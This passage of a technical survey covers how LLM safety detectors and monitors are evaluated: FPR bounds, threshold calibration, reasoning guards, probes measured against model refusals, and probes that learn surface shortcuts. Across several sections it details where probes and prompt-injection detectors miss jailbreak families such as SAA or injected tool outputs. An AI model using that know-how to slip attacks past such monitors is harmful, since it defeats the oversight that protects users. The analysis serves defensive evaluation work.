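Log-scale AUROC spaces the FPRs by factors of ten instead. Cunningham and colleagues used it in their comparison of probes and separate detectors, because they found ordinary AUROC unreliable at low FPRs and recall at a single FPR too noisy. They used the range from 0.1% to 10%. Written as an average, the measure is

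log-scale AUROC = ½ ∫ recall(10^u) du, for u from −3 to −1

where recall(10^u) is the recall at an FPR of 10^u. The range from 0.1% to 1% counts for half of the average, and the range from 1% to 10% for the other half.

These measures can differ widely for the same detector. Suppose a detector catches no harmful requests at FPRs below 0.1%, 20% of them between 0.1% and 1%, 95% between 1% and 10%, and all of them above 10%. Its AUROC is 0.99, its partial AUROC up to 10% is 0.87, and its log-scale AUROC is 0.58. None of these values shows that the detector is useless at FPRs below 0.1%, which is where precision starts to become acceptable in the example of a million requests.

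The difference also shows up in real comparisons. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, trained probes to require several pieces of evidence before firing, so that a single alarming word would not trigger them. The baseline already had an AUROC of 97.4%, and the new method added less than one percentage point, but it raised log-scale AUROC by 16.8% and recall at a 1% FPR by 35.6%.

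Log-scale AUROC still depends heavily on the test data. He and colleagues also tested a probe design by Kramár and colleagues on Llama 3.1. The probe scored 93.4% on a test whose benign items were ordinary conversations from WildChat, but 19.6% on another test made up of conversations about biology. Without a description of the benign items, readers can infer little from a score about how the detector would perform elsewhere.

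### F1 and the mix of the test set

F1 depends on how many benign requests the test includes. For a detector with a recall of 90% and an FPR of 2%, tested on 100 harmful requests, F1 is 0.94 if the test also has 100 benign requests, 0.86 if it has 1,000 and 0.46 if it has 10,000.

GuardBench, a widely used collection of 40 datasets for testing guard models, ranks them by F1. Its makers rejected the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages precision across the recall levels reached as the threshold falls, because they found that it gives too much weight to precision over recall and so hides important differences between models. F1 partly avoids this problem, since a model with perfect precision but 25% recall scores only 0.40.

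This is a reason to avoid one alternative to F1, but F1 has problems too. It describes a single operating point and treats a false alarm as being as bad as a miss. Like the alternative, it also depends on the mix of harmful and harmless examples in the test set. Abbasi and colleagues handle this by recalculating precision at stated prevalences, such as 1%, 2% and 10%, before averaging it. Testers could do the same for F1. Until they do, they can use F1 to compare detectors on one fixed test, but not to predict how any of them would do on real traffic.

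### The dispute over putting recall first

Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) argue in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* that recall should take priority over the other measures, because missing harmful content is riskier than flagging safe content. They ran 14 guard models on 79,331 texts and ranked them by recall. Qwen Guard, the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard, came first with 84.0%. Much larger models did worse, and gpt-oss-safeguard, with 20 billion parameters, caught only 24.9% of the harmful texts. The researchers call such models dangerously conservative and conclude that high precision cannot make up for low recall.

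The results tables do not list FPRs, but we can calculate them from recall, precision and the number of items in each class. The table below gives them for five of the models. Qwen Guard appears twice, once for each way of counting its "controversial" verdicts, which were counted as unsafe in the ranking.

| Guard model | Recall | Calculated FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Guard, "controversial" counted as unsafe | 84.0% | 46% | 68.8% |
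| Nemotron Safety | 77.3% | 31% | 74.9% |
| Granite Guardian | 68.8% | 25% | 76.8% |
| Qwen Guard, "controversial" counted as safe | 46.8% | 7% | 89.1% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 33.3% | 11% | 78.5% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 24.9% | 7% | 80.7% |

The model with the highest recall flagged almost half of the safe texts. A program that flagged every text would have ranked first on recall, with 100%. Its F1 would have been 0.71, higher than the scores of eight of the 14 models.

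Ranking detectors by recall can put one ahead of another just because its threshold is lower. Counting Qwen Guard's "controversial" label as safe would have moved it from first place to tenth. Comparing detectors at roughly the same false positive rate is fairer. At about 7%, Qwen Guard caught 47% of the harmful texts and gpt-oss-safeguard caught 25%, so Qwen Guard was the better detector of the two on this data.

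But this data is an odd basis for conclusions about harmful instructions. Harsh and colleagues pooled four datasets, and all 35,938 safe items come from one of them, RealToxicityPrompts, which consists of naturally occurring text that a program has scored for toxicity from 0 to 1. The researchers labelled a text unsafe if it scored above 0.5 on any of seven kinds of toxicity.

Many of the "safe" texts are close to that cutoff. More than half scored between 0.4 and 0.5, and only about a fifth scored 0.3 or lower. Qwen Guard would therefore probably block ordinary users far less often than its 46% false positive rate suggests. The scores also average each prompt with its continuation, but the researchers evaluated only prompts, so a label could depend on text that the guard model was never given.

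Raising the cutoff from 0.3 to 0.7 lowers Qwen Guard's precision from 96.5% to 33.8%, even though its answers stay the same, because the share of pooled items counted as unsafe falls from 91% to 24%. The researchers correctly point out that Qwen Guard has the highest recall at every cutoff, but this does not show that its false alarm rate is acceptable at any of them.

The recall figures have a similar problem. RealToxicityPrompts also supplies 73% of the unsafe items, while HarmBench and StrongREJECT, the two sets written as harmful requests, together supply 0.6%. Qwen Guard caught everything in HarmBench but only 55% of the StrongREJECT requests, while the next four models in the ranking caught every StrongREJECT request. For a company that wants to detect harmful instructions, the results on these two sets are more relevant than the overall ranking, and they favor a different model.

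The disagreement is about whether to compare single errors or total numbers of errors. One missed attack may well be worse than one false alarm, but the numbers of each are very different in real traffic. If Qwen Guard's rates held for the million requests in the earlier example, counting "controversial" as unsafe would catch 37 more of the 100 harmful requests and add about 390,000 false alarms, or more than 10,000 for each extra catch. Even if the increase in false alarms on ordinary traffic were a hundred times smaller, there would still be about 100 false alarms for each extra catch.

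That trade-off could be justified for biological weapons, where a single miss might be catastrophic and few users ask about the subject. It is hard to justify for insults, which make up a large part of this benchmark.

Over-blocking can also make a product unusable. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) tested prompt injection detectors on harmless outputs from the tools that agents use. Two detectors, ProtectAI v2 and PIGuard, flagged about 30% of the outputs in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and banking tasks. Because an agent reads several outputs per task, these false alarms would have stopped 69% and 60% of the tasks, respectively. ProtectAI v2 had flagged only 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, so testing it on ordinary text would not have revealed the problem. Other detectors in the same test flagged less than 1% of the tool outputs.

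*No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) counts every rejection of a harmless prompt as a failure of usability and weighs it against the remaining risk from attacks. Combining such measures into one score can be misleading, however. *SoK* (2025), a survey of defences against jailbreaks, averages two scores for resistance to attacks and one each for FPR, delay and memory use. A program that did nothing would get perfect scores on the last three. A small detector called Prompt-Guard ranked first even though one of its attack scores was low.

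The most useful single result is probably recall at a stated FPR, with the FPR measured on a stated kind of benign traffic. Someone who cares mostly about recall can choose a higher FPR and see how much more benign traffic the detector would flag.

### How many items a claim needs

All these figures are estimates from a sample. If a detector catches 90 of 100 harmful requests, a 95% confidence interval for its recall runs from about 83% to 94%. Low FPRs are harder to establish because a test may produce few false alarms or none.

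Suppose a detector flags none of *n* independent benign items. If its true FPR is *f*, the chance of this is (1 − *f*)^*n*. The largest *f* for which that chance is at least 5% is an upper bound on the FPR with 95% confidence. For small rates, this bound is close to 3/*n*.

Claiming that the FPR is below 0.1% requires at least 2,995 benign items with no false alarms. One false alarm raises the requirement to about 4,700 items, two raise it to about 6,300, and five to about 10,500.

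These are minimums, and a good detector could easily fail such a test by chance. A detector with a true FPR of 0.05% would produce no false alarms on 2,995 items only about 22% of the time. The tester would need about 19,000 items to have an 80% chance of confirming that its rate is below 0.1%.

If a detector flagged none of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its FPR would be 0.093%, just low enough to support a claim of 0.1%. Many researchers prefer two-sided intervals, which leave 2.5% at each end instead of 5% at one. The upper bound would then be 0.11%, just too high to support that claim.

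Zero flags would still be compatible with a false positive rate as high as 0.093%. At that rate, the service with a million requests would get about 930 false alarms, and with 90 true alarms its precision would be 9%. Precision could therefore be anywhere from 9% to 100%. The result would also apply only to coding sessions. It would not measure the false positive rate for nurses, chemistry students, or security researchers whose sessions look more like attacks.

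Smaller tests leave the false positive rate much less certain. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) describes a scanner that flagged none of 270 benign skills (add-on packages for agents), with a reported 95% interval of 0 to 1.4% for the false positive rate. According to the paper, these skills were easy cases because a generator had made them to contain nothing malicious, and real skills would be a harder test.

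Abbasi and colleagues' detector flagged none of 825 benign sessions. They put its FPR at 0.4% at most, and its precision at 77% or more if 2% of sessions were attacks. That is a strong result for fairly common attacks, but if only one session in 10,000 were an attack, the same bound on FPR would mean that precision could be as low as about 2%.

Wrong labels also limit how accurately FPR can be measured. If three of 3,000 items labelled benign are harmful, a perfect detector would flag them and have a measured FPR of 0.1%. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) sampled eight records and found one labelled benign that asked for software to hijack a vehicle's controls.

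### Why related items count for less

The calculations above assume that each item is drawn independently from the traffic, but test items often come in groups of similar items. Messages from one conversation share a subject and a user, and requests from one dataset share an author or a generating model. If a detector wrongly flags one item in a group, it is more likely to flag the others. The 24 bomb-making requests in AdvBench are closer to one independent observation than to 24.

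A standard correction divides the number of items by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of items in each group and ρ is the correlation between the detector's errors within a group. Suppose the 3,217 coding sessions above came from 200 developers, about 16 each, and ρ was 0.1. The sessions would then count as about 1,280 independent ones, and zero flags would support an upper bound of 0.23% on the FPR. The tester could not estimate ρ from this result, because a test without errors doesn't show how errors cluster.

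The effect can be much larger. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) describes a detector that looks for agents acting on false information planted in their memory. The researchers' first reported FPR came from sessions in which an attack had failed, so they measured it again on 4,160 ordinary benign sessions from 13 language models. The detector fired whenever an agent consulted its memory before sending a message. Only some models do this habitually, so the FPR depended mainly on which model was running.

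The overall FPR was 41.2%. Treating all 4,160 sessions as independent would give a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points. But adding 200 sessions from a fourteenth model, which never consulted its memory first, lowered the rate to 39.3%, a drop of 1.9 points. Because the original sessions came from only 13 models, the effective sample size for estimating how the detector would perform on a new model is much closer to 13 than to 4,160.

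Testers can allow for this by resampling whole groups. Abbasi and colleagues had 2,686 recorded agent sessions, but these covered only 117 user tasks. To calculate confidence intervals, they repeatedly drew tasks at random, with all their sessions, and measured how much the results varied. This accounts for similarity between sessions of the same task, but not for other features the sessions share. GPT-4o produced 81% of the hijacked sessions, so the intervals are little guide to how well the detectors would recognise a hijacked agent built on another model.

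## Setting the alarm threshold for real traffic

An operator has to choose a threshold before the traffic arrives. The usual procedure needs only benign data:

1. Choose a false-alarm budget α, such as 5%.
2. Run the detector on a calibration set of benign prompts.
3. Set the threshold τ at the (1 − α) quantile of their scores, so that a fraction α of the prompts score above it.
4. Freeze τ and measure the realised false positive rate on separate benign prompts.

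The threshold is τ = Q₁₋α({s(x) : x ∈ C}), where s(x) is the score of prompt x and C is the calibration set. The detector flags x if s(x) > τ. The operator sets τ without considering recall, then measures the recall that results.

With 200 calibration prompts and a 5% budget, τ is the 190th lowest score, and ten prompts score above it. Another 200 prompts from the same traffic would give a somewhat different τ. If no two scores are equal, the true false positive rate follows a Beta(11, 190) distribution, however the scores are distributed. The table gives the range that contains the true rate in 90% of such calibrations.

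| Calibration prompts | Budget | Prompts above τ | True false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5% | 10 | 3.1% to 8.3% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 50 | 4.0% to 6.3% |
| 200 | 1% | 2 | 0.4% to 3.1% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 0.6% to 1.7% |

The separate test in step 4 adds its own sampling error. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) calibrated on 200 prompts for a 5% false-positive budget and treated measured rates up to about 9% as compatible with chance.

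To be 95% sure that the true false positive rate is at most 5%, an operator with 200 calibration prompts can let only four score above the threshold instead of ten, which lowers recall. A company with plenty of traffic can do better by using a larger calibration set, but someone has to check that the prompts are benign. If ten of 1,000 calibration prompts are actually harmful and score highest, a threshold set to flag 1% of the prompts will flag only those ten, and nearly every benign prompt will score below it.

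Some researchers instead choose the threshold that maximises F1. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) chose the threshold with the best macro-F1 on validation data and then kept it fixed. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for attacks and for benign prompts. Their validation set had 108 attacks and 41 benign prompts, so the threshold suited a service where most prompts are attacks.

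The detector with the best macro-F1 often did not have the best recall at a fixed false positive rate. On a mix of HarmBench requests and Alpaca instructions, a fine-tuned DeBERTa model had the best macro-F1, at 0.753, and caught 33.7% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate. A RoBERTa model combined with hand-written rules had a macro-F1 of 0.750 but caught 45.6% of attacks at the same false positive rate.

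### Thresholds from curated prompts

The ranges in the table assume that the calibration prompts and the later traffic come from the same source. Tehabsim and colleagues tested what happens when they do not. They used four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna) and five detectors:

- MTK compares a prompt's activations at each layer with those of 1,600 reference prompts, half of them malicious. It scores how unusual the resulting pattern is for a benign prompt.
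- A linear probe learns from the same 1,600 prompts.
- GradSafe compares gradients, which measure how training on a prompt would change the model's parameters.
- HiddenDetect looks for signs of refusal in the model's activations.
- Windowed perplexity measures how improbable each stretch of the text is to a language model, and serves as a simple baseline.

The researchers first set each threshold to allow at most 5% false positives on 200 prompts from Dolly, a set of instructions written by Databricks employees. They then applied it to 500 benign prompts from real users in ToxicChat.

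| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

Sixteen of the 20 false positive rates exceed 9%, so chance is unlikely to explain most of them. Results were similar on WildChat, the other set of real prompts.

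The thresholds were too low because Dolly prompts tend to score lower than real users' prompts. For MTK and the linear probe, this is partly because their benign references include other Dolly prompts. But windowed perplexity has no references, and its false-positive rate was still two to three times the budget.

The researchers also ruled out two simpler explanations. Removing WildChat prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak changed little, and calibrating MTK on ToxicChat samples as small as the Dolly set still gave a lower false positive rate than the Dolly threshold did.

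They then recalibrated on about 1,000 real-user prompts. On Llama-2, this lowered MTK's false positive rate to 5.4%, but its average recall over twelve families of jailbreak attacks fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. A developer who reported the 96.5% recall alongside the nominal 5% false positive budget would have overstated MTK's performance on real traffic.

### High AUROC with almost no recall

The average was 57%, but results varied widely between attack families. After recalibration, MTK missed most attacks in some families, even though it ranked those attacks well above benign prompts.

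| Attack family and model | AUROC | Recall at the 5% budget |
|---|---|---|
| SAA on Llama-2 | 0.942 | 11.4% |
| SAA on Llama-3 | 0.918 | 0.2% |
| Zulu on Llama-2 | 0.902 | 3.4% |
| AutoDAN on Mistral | 0.925 | 10.8% |
| DrAttack on Mistral | 0.928 | 12.4% |

The AUROC for an attack family is the average share of benign prompts that its prompts outscore. On Llama-2, SAA prompts outscored 94.2% of benign prompts on average, but the threshold for a 5% false-positive budget is above about 95% of benign prompts. A family whose scores all cluster around the 94th percentile of benign scores will therefore have a high AUROC and almost no recall. If every attack scores just below the threshold for a false-positive budget α, recall is zero and the AUROC is 1 − α, which is 0.95 for a 5% budget and 0.99 for a 1% budget.

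The SAA scores on Llama-2 were clustered, so recall rose from 11.4% to 100% as the false positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. If the attack and benign scores had followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.942 would have meant a recall of about 72% at a 5% false positive rate.

A slightly lower threshold would fix this case, but not all missed attacks score so close to the threshold. MTK's failure on SAA with Llama-3 was more stable. HiddenDetect's AUROC for SAA on Llama-3 was 0.090, so it scored most of the attacks below most benign prompts, and developers would have to change how it scores prompts to fix this.

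The original SAA prompts all made the same request, so the researchers built 850 more with different requests. MTK's recall was again low, at 11.2% on Llama-2 and 0.7% on Llama-3. When the researchers removed the text that the attack adds, MTK caught 93.5% of the same requests on Llama-2 and 96.9% on Llama-3.

Recall is much lower at a 1% false-positive rate. Among detectors that use the model's internals, the linear probe on Llama-3 had the highest average recall over the twelve families, at 41.6%, although the highest average AUROC was 0.962. MTK averaged between 12.5% and 36.9%, depending on the model. Windowed perplexity caught every SAA prompt on three of the models but never averaged more than 17.1%.

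Changing MTK's reference prompts can change its recall as much as moving the threshold. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the malicious references with prompts resembling SAA attacks and then recalibrated. On Llama-3, recall on SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average recall on the other families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered recall on SAA from 43.8% to 32.4% and average recall on the other families from 47.2% to 9.5%. A developer who changes the references therefore needs to retest every attack family, even if the false positive rate stays within the allowed limit.

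The exact recall figures may not apply to newer or larger models, and the averages give a family of 19 prompts the same weight as one of 500. The attacks were published prompts not adapted to the detectors, so a determined attacker could do better. But many of the missed prompts may have done little harm. In a manual check of 40 replies that a HarmBench-based test had marked as harmful, only three gave help that someone could act on. The comparison between detectors is imperfect because the researchers had to adapt HiddenDetect for all four models and GradSafe for three.

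### Tool outputs need their own calibration

Even real user prompts are the wrong data for calibrating a detector that screens what an AI agent's tools return. *Passing the Test You Trained On* compares 15 prompt injection detectors on tool output.

*Passing the Test You Trained On* uses tool outputs from two sets of simulated tasks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, the second of which covers customer service for a shop and an airline. Both include the correct sequence of tool calls for each task. A program ran those calls in a clean environment without a language model, producing 339 outputs from AgentDojo and 1,533 from τ-bench. All are benign because no attacker had touched the data.

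ProtectAI v2 rarely flagged web pages or emails, but it flagged about 30% of AgentDojo outputs and had a false positive rate of 66.9% on τ-bench. Qualifire Sentinel showed the opposite pattern, flagging 18.2% of ordinary text (web pages, emails and software documentation) but only 0.9% of AgentDojo outputs and none from τ-bench. An operator who compared the two only on ordinary text would have chosen ProtectAI v2, the worse detector for an agent.

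The flagged outputs can be routine. PIGuard gave its highest possible score, 1.00, to a banking tool's message that a password had been updated. The outputs' format seems to cause many of these errors. Removing the field names from AgentDojo outputs cut PIGuard's false positive rate from 20.0% to 6.7% and barely changed its recall.

Rankings by false positive rate were more consistent across the two sets of tool outputs than rankings by recall at a 1% false positive rate. Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and around 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.67 for false positive rate and 0.28 for recall. Calibrating on similar tool outputs can therefore control false alarms without ensuring that the detector finds attacks.

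With a higher threshold, the detectors that had flagged too much missed almost all injected outputs on AgentDojo. At a 1% false positive rate, ProtectAI v2 caught 0.5% of them and PIGuard caught 2.1%. PIGuard caught 95.1% at the same rate on BIPIA, a test made of emails, tables and code, but its training data included 1,116 BIPIA inputs. Horizon-Labs, a detector trained on text that resembles tool outputs, caught 82.2% on AgentDojo and 100% on τ-bench.

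Even these figures are somewhat optimistic, because the 1% thresholds were set on the same benign outputs used in the test. An operator would have to set the threshold in advance, on outputs from its own tools. It would also need a lower false-positive rate per output than per task, since a task involves several outputs.

### Why a threshold needs graded scores

The quantile rule works only if the highest-scoring benign prompts have different scores. Suppose a detector gives 3% of benign prompts a score of exactly 1. Any threshold below 1 flags at least those 3%, and a threshold of 1 flags nothing, so no threshold gives a 1% false positive rate.

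Detectors that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict tend to produce such scores. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on the training data of GuardReasoner, a reasoning guard model, and tested it with and without reasoning. The detector's score was the probability of the word "Unsafe" relative to "Safe".

At the default threshold of 0.5, the reasoning version caught 76.9% of harmful texts and flagged 15.3% of benign ones. When the researchers raised the threshold to allow only 1% false positives, recall fell to 13.8%. Without reasoning, the same model caught 40.0% of harmful texts at the same false positive rate. Reasoning generally improved accuracy in the study, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would probably have chosen the reasoning version.

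To find the cause, Chegini and colleagues interrupted the reasoning after each token and measured the score. In one example, the estimated probability that a safe request was unsafe rose from 9% to 99%. The average score of the false positives also rose steadily during the reasoning. By the end, many benign requests scored as high as the clearest harmful ones, so a strict threshold could not separate them.

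Asking a model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100 works no better than the word-probability score. With QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, stated confidence gave an average recall of 15.5% at a 1% false positive rate, and zero recall on four of nine datasets. The word-probability score gave 16.8% with reasoning and 30.6% without it. The researchers suggest that models use too few distinct numbers for an operator to set a precise threshold.

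*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) found the same problem in a reasoning guard model for images and text. Almost all of its scores (99.8%) were at zero or one, and at a 1% false positive rate it kept only about a tenth of its recall. Na's own guard model, which gives a verdict without reasoning, has more evenly spread scores, and its confidence differs from its accuracy by only 4.3 percentage points on average.

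That kind of accuracy is useful for deciding which cases to send to a person, but it does not guarantee high recall at a strict threshold. Rescaling the scores reduced Na's gap to 1.5 points. Because this rescaling keeps the scores in the same order, it cannot change recall at a given false positive rate, and it would not help a reasoning guard whose scores have already merged at the extremes.

Two partial remedies let the model keep reasoning. Instructing QwQ-32B to answer "unsafe" only when at least 90% certain raised its recall on ToxicChat from 21.5% to 40.1% at a 1% false positive rate. Chegini and colleagues also got good results by averaging the scores from runs with and without reasoning, but they were detecting false statements in a model's answers, not harmful requests. Reasoning looks better suited to a second check than to a first detector that must meet a strict limit on false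 positives. However, Na tested only one reasoning guard, and a different scoring method might preserve more of the ranking.

### Comparing a detector with the model's own refusals

Any detector can catch more harmful prompts by flagging more prompts overall, so a fair comparison gives each detector the same number of false alarms. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) compares activation probes in this way with the monitored model's own refusals, a baseline that most evaluations omit.

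This baseline matters because a model that refuses a request has already prevented the harm. A probe should catch the harmful requests that the model would answer. If it detects only that the model is about to refuse, it can score well on a test and still add little protection.

The researchers tested 38 probes on 15 open models. They used 1,712 harmful prompts, reworded to look less harmful or to get past safeguards, and 536 benign prompts with alarming words or jailbreak-style wording. The median model refused 32.1% of the harmful prompts and 4.5% of the benign ones. For each model, they set the probe's threshold so that it flagged exactly as many benign prompts as the model refused, typically about 24.

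| Detector | Harmful prompts caught (median) |
|---|---|
| The model's own refusals | 32.1% |
| Latent Guard, at the end of the request | 22.5% |
| Linear probe, at the end of the request | 31.5% |
| Latent Guard, just before the reply | 43.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 39.5% |

Latent Guard is a published probe that compares a prompt's activations with the average activations for harmful and harmless requests. When it read activations at the end of the request, it caught fewer harmful prompts than refusal did in 13 of the 15 models. When it read them just before the reply, it caught more than refusal did in 12 models and fewer in none.

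To find out whether that better result came from recognising harm, Mishra and colleagues looked at prompts that one model refused and another answered. If the probes on models A and B both measured only the harm in the text, they would score each prompt the same, and could not both predict their own model's refusals. The researchers calculated

Π = π_AB + π_BA − 1

where π_AB is the AUROC of A's probe in predicting A's refusals on these prompts, and π_BA is the same for B. Π is 0 if the two probes share one score and positive if each follows its own model. Latent Guard's median Π was 0.05 at the end of the request and 0.42 just before the reply. For comparison, the model's own probability of starting its reply with a refusal phrase had a Π of 0.49.

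The probe that beat refusal was therefore largely detecting the model's decision to refuse, as was every other probe that clearly beat refusal. Part of the advantage also came from the crude baseline, which identified refusals by searching for stock phrases. In an audit of 135 replies to harmful prompts that this search had counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Many of the others were partial or cleaned-up answers, or refusals that didn't use the stock phrases.

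A probe with the same recall as refusal can still help if it catches different prompts, because a deployed detector works alongside refusal. When harmful requests were wrapped in persuasive arguments, models refused only 4.7% of them. Most probes caught more, with those applied at the end of the request catching up to 26%. But the false alarms of the two safeguards also add up, so the best test would compare refusal alone with refusal plus the probe at the same total false positive rate. Llama Guard 3 is a promising candidate for this test because it doesn't use the monitored model's activations and still caught more than refusal did in nine models.

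The choice of benign prompts could have reversed the study's conclusion. In a separate analysis, the researchers set thresholds on plain benign prompts, of which the median model refused 1%. A linear probe then flagged 35% of the reworded benign prompts, and Llama Guard 3 flagged 37%. Without the reworded prompts, the probe would have looked much better than refusal, because it flagged 79% of the jailbreak prompts that the models had answered.

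## Testing whether a detector recognises intent or only surface cues

A detector can do well on a test without recognising harm if some other feature, which researchers call a shortcut, separates the harmful requests from the benign ones. Shortcuts usually come from the way testers assemble their data. Testers often take all the harmful requests from some datasets and all the benign ones from others, so anything that identifies the dataset also predicts the label.

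Suppose a developer trains a classifier on two invented sources, one of harmful questions and one of benign commands.

| | Harmful | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| Training sources | "How do I get into my neighbour's email?" "How can I forge a doctor's note?" | "Write a poem about autumn." "List three uses for vinegar." |
| New sources | "Write a message that tricks my aunt into sending me money." | "How do I get back into my own email?" |

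The classifier needs only to flag anything that ends in a question mark. On the training sources, this gives 100% recall and no false positives. On the new sources, it misses the harmful command and flags the benign question, so its recall is zero and its false positive rate is 100%.

A random split does not reveal the fault, because the test items still come from the same two sources and the harmful ones are still all questions. Collecting more data from those sources would only make the misleading result more precise.

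### Holding out whole datasets

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much this matters on 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts. The prompts include harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections, attempts to extract a password, and benign text. Two datasets shared a system prompt, so Fomin merged them, leaving 17. Six of these contain only malicious prompts, five contain only benign ones, and six contain both.

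Fomin trained probes on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and tested them in two ways. Ordinary cross-validation splits all the prompts at random into five parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other four. The stricter method trains on 16 datasets and tests on the one left out. AUROC was 0.996 with the random split and 0.912 with whole datasets held out, which means the share of harmful-benign pairs that the probes ranked in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Across four models, AUROC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

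Results varied widely between datasets. At the default threshold, the Llama probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench but only 42.8% of HarmBench. It flagged 0.4% of Dolly instructions and 17.4% of Enron emails. Results also varied between models. On InjecAgent, a set of injections in tool outputs, the probe caught 98.9% with Llama-3.1-8B and none with Qwen-3.5-2B.

Some of the AUROC loss may come from comparing scores across 17 separately trained classifiers, whose scales could differ. But accuracy at a fixed threshold also fell, which an operator would notice directly. On six datasets with their own test splits, accuracy was 1.2 to 25.4 points lower when the probe had not been trained on the dataset being tested.

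Single-class datasets make the shortcut easy, but they don't account for the whole drop in accuracy. Accuracy still fell by an average of 12.5 points on five of the six mixed datasets (Fomin left out the sixth, which is 95% malicious). A mixed dataset can have its own regularities, such as a phrase that appears in most of its attacks.

A classifier trained to identify each prompt's source dataset from the activations was also right 89.1% of the time. Fomin tried to remove this information by deleting the 16 directions in activation space that best identify the dataset. The detector's accuracy on held-out datasets fell by 1.75 points, while deleting 16 random directions barely changed it. The directions that identify datasets therefore seem to overlap with those that identify attacks. None of the seven remedies Fomin tried raised accuracy by more than 0.7 points.

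### Three tests of what a probe has learned

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tried to find out which surface cues probes use. They trained each probe on one harmful and one benign dataset, with at most 500 prompts from each. Accuracy on a random split was above 98%. They then used HarmBench to test probes trained on Alpaca and ForbiddenQuestions. On seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, recall was between 0% and 7.5%.

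This is close to the toy example. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca and HarmBench consist largely of commands, so a probe that learned to treat commands as benign would miss most of HarmBench. Fomin's probes, which were trained on many more sources, did much better on HarmBench. More varied training data seems to reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

In their first test, Wang and colleagues compared the probes with a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short word sequences. Its accuracy on random splits was between 84% and 100%, and usually above 95%. This shows that a detector can pass these tests by counting words, but it does not prove that the probes use the same cues.

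In the second test, GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of each request with something benign but kept the sentence structure. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A detector that recognises harm should pass nearly all of these requests, but the probes flagged between 63% and 92% of them. When GPT-4o then reworded the harmless requests to change their structure, the probes flagged between 0% and 17%.

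The rewording results suggest that the probes had learned sentence structure. However, GPT-4o was instructed to choose replacements that sound like the original words, which produced some odd sentences. Rewording may have helped partly by making those sentences sound normal. Applying the same rewording to the original harmful requests would be a useful control, because a probe that relies on structure should start to miss them.

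The third test used XSTest's harmless questions with alarming words, and the probes flagged 40% to 80% of them.

Wang and colleagues also asked three of the models directly whether each prompt was harmful. The models were right on at least 96.5% of the prompts in HarmBench and AdvBench and at least 99.8% of those in Alpaca and Dolly. The models can therefore tell these datasets apart without any training on them, even though the probes could not do so reliably. But these datasets are easy, and the result doesn't show how the models would judge the rewritten requests.

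### Shortcuts outside the text

In agent sessions, a detector may be able to flag an injection from its position in the session or the length of the tool output, without using what the text says. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, studied probes that check an agent just after it reads a tool's output. The standard test compares moments when the agent has just read an injection with other moments in the same attacked sessions. These moments tend to occur at different points in a session, and an injection makes the tool output longer.

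Kale and Vishwanath trained a simple classifier on seven numbers, such as the step in the session and the length of the latest output, and its AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.98. They then tested ordinary probes on the same moments in sessions without an injection, so that position no longer indicated whether there was an injection. At the default threshold, the probes flagged a median of 80% of these harmless moments, even though their AUROC on the standard test was at least 0.97.

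Adding such harmless moments to the training data, along with harmless notices formatted like attacks, cut the median share of harmless moments flagged to 17% in applications the probe had trained on. With a threshold set on normal traffic, the new probe caught 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, compared with 79% for the ordinary probe. Most of that gain came from changing the classifier, which alone raised recall to 91%. In applications it had not trained on, the new probe flagged only 6% of the harmless moments, but at the default threshold it caught just 58% of injections written as plain text, compared with 95% for the ordinary probe.

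### Ranking pairs and separating them

Schwarz tested whether probes trained on broad data can tell harmful requests from legitimate ones on the same topic. The main test had 70 pairs of similarly phrased requests, one harmful and one harmless. For each of five models, Schwarz fitted a probe on 100 AdvBench requests and 100 Alpaca instructions, and set the threshold to catch about 95% of a second AdvBench sample.

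The probes' AUROC was between 0.996 and 0.999 on a test with AdvBench and XSTest, but between 0.701 and 0.860 on the 70 pairs. The table gives the number of pairs in which the harmful request scored higher and the number of requests each probe flagged.

| Model | Pairs in the right order (of 70) | Harmful requests flagged (of 70) | Harmless requests flagged (of 70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58 | 70 | 69 |
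| Mistral 7B | 62 | 69 | 69 |
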